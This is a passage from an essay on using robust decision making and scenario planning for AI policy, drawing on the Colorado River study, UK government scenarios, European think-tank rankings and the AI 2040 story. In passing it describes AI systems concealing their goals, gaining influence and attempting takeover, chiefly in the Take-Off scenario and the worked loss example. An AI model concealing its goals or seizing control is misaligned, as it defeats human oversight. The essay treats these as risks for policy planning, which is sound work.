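The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with the seven states that share it, began a study with those states. They used RDM to assess whether the river could meet their needs until 2060.

They combined many possible climates with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation, which gave 23,508 futures. They concentrated on two goals. The first was for the upper states to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow to the lower states, averaged over ten years (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres). The second was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

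Under existing management, both goals failed in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without believing any particular climate forecast.

The states then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination, reusing wastewater and helping farms and cities use less water. In futures where the supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A more environmentally focused package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. RDM made this tradeoff clear but did not identify a best package, and the states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to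 regret.

The study is good evidence that governments with conflicting interests can use RDM on a large problem. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for AI, because the water planners had long records of the river's flow and a detailed simulation of its 12 main reservoirs. Nobody has an equivalent model of how AI companies, governments and AI systems will behave. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to bring RDM to AI policy, reports finding no computer modelling of this kind in the field. It also warns that think tanks that built their plans on one shared model would tend to make the same mistakes.

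### Plans that respond to warning signs

The Colorado packages were adaptive plans, which change course when agreed warning signs appear. Each year the simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the past five years. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next measure on the list. Keeping the existing system did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, although they built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

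An adaptive plan could also pass the threshold test, where no policy met the limits of 650, 300 and 30. Suppose the government begins with staged rules and switches to central control if it sees signs of a coming takeover attempt. If the warning arrives in time in half of those attempts, the average loss from takeover falls from 700 to 650. If there are also false alarms in a tenth of the other futures, the loss in a power seizure rises from 250 to 275, and the loss under ordinary progress from 25 to 28.5. The plan then meets all three limits. But if there are false alarms in a fifth of the other futures, the loss under ordinary progress rises to 32 and the plan fails.

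*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) outlines an adaptive plan for the danger that AI companies hand their own research over to AI. The government would specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues leave the most difficult part of the plan, setting the levels, for later analysis.

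Warning signs are harder to find for AI than for water supplies. A reservoir's level is easy to measure, but companies and governments have reasons to hide what their AI can do. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out that, as a result, a sign may appear only when it is already time to act. Rules that make developers report their progress and accidents are therefore part of an adaptive plan, even if they don't directly prevent harm.

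The government must also be able to reverse its first step. A plan to start with open access and restrict it if trouble appears isn't really adaptive, because open access can't be reversed.

### The British government's five futures

Governments that use scenarios for AI have so far relied mostly on written ones instead of simulations. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) gives British officials five futures to test any policy against.

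The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five important and highly uncertain factors: AI's capabilities, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, which made 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations whose outcomes didn't make sense together, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

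For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because people might use AI widely without losing their jobs. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and rewrote the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Use is limited, few people lose their jobs, and defences mostly keep up with attacks |
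| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Open models nearly catch up with closed ones, and malicious use spreads |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most mental tasks | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
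| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | The United States and China race, and AI systems conceal their goals and gain influence |

The scenarios assume the British government does nothing new, so officials can add a policy and consider what would change. The office deliberately gives no likelihoods. It also says the future could combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another, so officials can't treat the five as separate possibilities with a 20% chance each.

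The five scenarios from the Government Office for Science have gaps. The office acknowledges that it generally assumes people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, although laws or public distrust might prevent that. None of the scenarios centres on a small group seizing power, so an official who used only this set might not notice that central control makes a power seizure worse. Scenario sets also go out of date quickly. The office published its 2023 scenarios in April 2025 and replaced them 14 months later.

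### Which European policies survived

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used scenarios to choose policies. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, which it picked for variety as well as plausibility. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, countries cooperate after an accident or a credible warning. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development.

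Evaluators for CFG's *AI Preparedness* judged more than forty policies for Europe on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending each policy and named their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

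Most of the twenty policies that held up would give Europe more money, skills or equipment. They include a unified capital market, better pay for AI experts in government, faster permits for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence and research on AI safety. Others would build tools for checking that countries keep their agreements. None would license developers or limit how powerful AI can become.

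That result depends partly on CFG's goal and scoring. CFG looked for policies that strengthen Europe's strategic position, which isn't the same as making a catastrophe less likely. More data centres, for example, might help Europe in all five futures but also intensify the race to build powerful AI. CFG also says it preferred robust, tractable policies to those that suit only one scenario or are politically difficult. A policy could therefore do badly because it was politically difficult, whatever its effects. This didn't exclude every such policy, since the unified capital market made the list even though CFG rates its political prospects as low.

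Evaluators scored the policies one at a time, but CFG warns against picking only some of them. A joint European AI laboratory, for example, would need the new data centres. If governments carry out only part of the list, the scores are a poor guide to how that part would perform.

Fist and colleagues recommend a similar list of 23 "low-regret" measures in their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The measures had to address serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and bring some benefit even if the feared risks never appeared. They also had to avoid penalising the most cautious companies and countries or creating regulators who might misuse their powers. Many of the measures seem to meet these criteria, such as protecting whistleblowers and paying for government testers. But the list also includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking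 equipment, and people who expect such controls to backfire wouldn't call them low-regret.

### Where two opposing camps agree

Another way to look for robust policies is to ask people with opposite expectations what they would both support. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own research and developers risking the loss of control over it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower change. In 2025 both groups contributed to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists the measures they jointly support:

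- research on aligning AI, along with other controls that would still work if alignment failed
- keeping current AI systems from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
- rules that make leading developers explain their safety measures, regular independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- technical experts in government who can follow and test AI
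- spreading useful AI through the economy, though not as fast as possible
- watching for any company that uses AI to improve its AI rapidly and in secret

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters on audits despite disagreeing about the future, which makes their agreement useful evidence. Audits still catch ordinary faults if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and they might reveal a system that is becoming dangerous if the forecasters are right.

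But people can agree on a measure without agreeing that it is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI's effects even if alignment remains imperfect, while the *AI 2027* forecasters expect those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. The two groups also didn't have to settle how much to spend on each measure or what to give up for it, which is where most political disputes begin.

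### Testing a policy against one detailed story

Broad scenarios can hide problems because each covers so much in a few lines. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allies agree on safety standards, but checking that countries comply remains difficult. An official can test a policy against that future without working out who does the checking or what equipment they use.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which the proposed policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is still acting in their own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

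The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before AI became better than people at programming. When the writers reached that point in the story, they realised that neither country could reliably check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They went back several steps and added a crash programme to develop it. A set of broad scenarios might have shown that an agreement would be valuable, but not that work on this technology had to start well before the negotiations.

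The same test shows when a policy doesn't address the danger people have in mind. Suppose a company is unsure whether its most powerful model is safe, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause may have prevented some earlier risky releases, but it doesn't resolve the company's dilemma. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still help against misuse, where courts would survive to enforce it, or as one part of a larger plan.

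*AI 2040*, the finished story that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the two countries delaying superintelligence until 2040. It is detailed enough to include figures that officials can dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. The group calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose within that time. This is a stricter requirement than slowing AI down.

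A detailed story can also mislead. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can picture it easily, and a writer may become more confident without having resolved the difficult parts. In *AI 2040*, the American government makes only good decisions, so the story doesn't test how the plan would work under a careless government. *AI 2040* also describes the alternatives to Plan A in less detail, but the most detailed plan isn't necessarily the best. One of its writers said in a discussion of the plan that one alternative, Plan S, which commenters associated with a much longer delay, "might even be better than Plan A".

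Broad scenarios and detailed stories work best together. An official can test a policy against many futures to find out where it fails, then write a story set in one of them to find out how it fails. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Infinite Potential*. They took 119 people, including senior officials, through ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, and looked for the decisions and missing capabilities that would matter most.

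### Objections to robust policies

Critics can say that RDM only hides the probabilities, because choosing which futures to simulate can have the same effect as deciding which are likely. In the example above, staged rules met the goal in 41 of 49 futures and open access in 35. If the analyst had excluded takeover probabilities above 10% as too far-fetched, 21 futures would have remained. Open access would have met the goal in all of them and staged rules in only 13.

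This is a good reason not to choose a policy by counting futures, but the count is RDM's least important result. RDM also identifies where staged rules fail, and in both versions they fail when takeover is very unlikely and a power seizure is fairly likely. An official can then ask whether that situation is likely enough to worry about, which is easier than assigning a probability to every future. The range still has to include what actually happens, and no method can guarantee that.

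Counting how many tests a policy passes can also hide a catastrophe. With limits of 650, 300 and 30, staged rules and open access look equally good because each passes two tests out of three, but staged rules exceed the takeover limit by 50 and open access exceeds it by 250. Similarly, a policy that worked well in four of the British government's five futures and led to disaster in the fifth, Take-Off, would have a success rate of 80%. Officials can avoid this problem by giving each catastrophe its own limit and not letting good results elsewhere make up for exceeding it. This gives catastrophes extra weight, and officials should say so.

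The complaint that robust lists favour mild policies is harder to answer, because the lists for Europe and the United States support it. People choosing policies that nobody strongly dislikes will usually leave out the drastic ones. If only a drastic policy could prevent an AI takeover, a list made this way would probably omit it.

A robust policy doesn't have to be mild, though. The climate policy that Rennels and colleagues chose by minimax regret, for example, was far from mild. A follow-up to the Colorado study concluded that if there was a 30% chance of a severe decline in the river, even the full list of measures would probably be too weak, and the states would need more radical changes such as new water markets. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes avoiding disaster the main goal for the United States, whatever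 course AI takes. A policy has to do more than be harmless in every scenario to meet that goal.

An official can check whether a list of policies is too mild by asking how much it would change the worst scenario. The package of preparations in the invented example is cheap and helps against both takeover and a power seizure, so it would probably appear on any list of robust measures. But it lowers the loss from a takeover attempt under staged rules by less than 4%.
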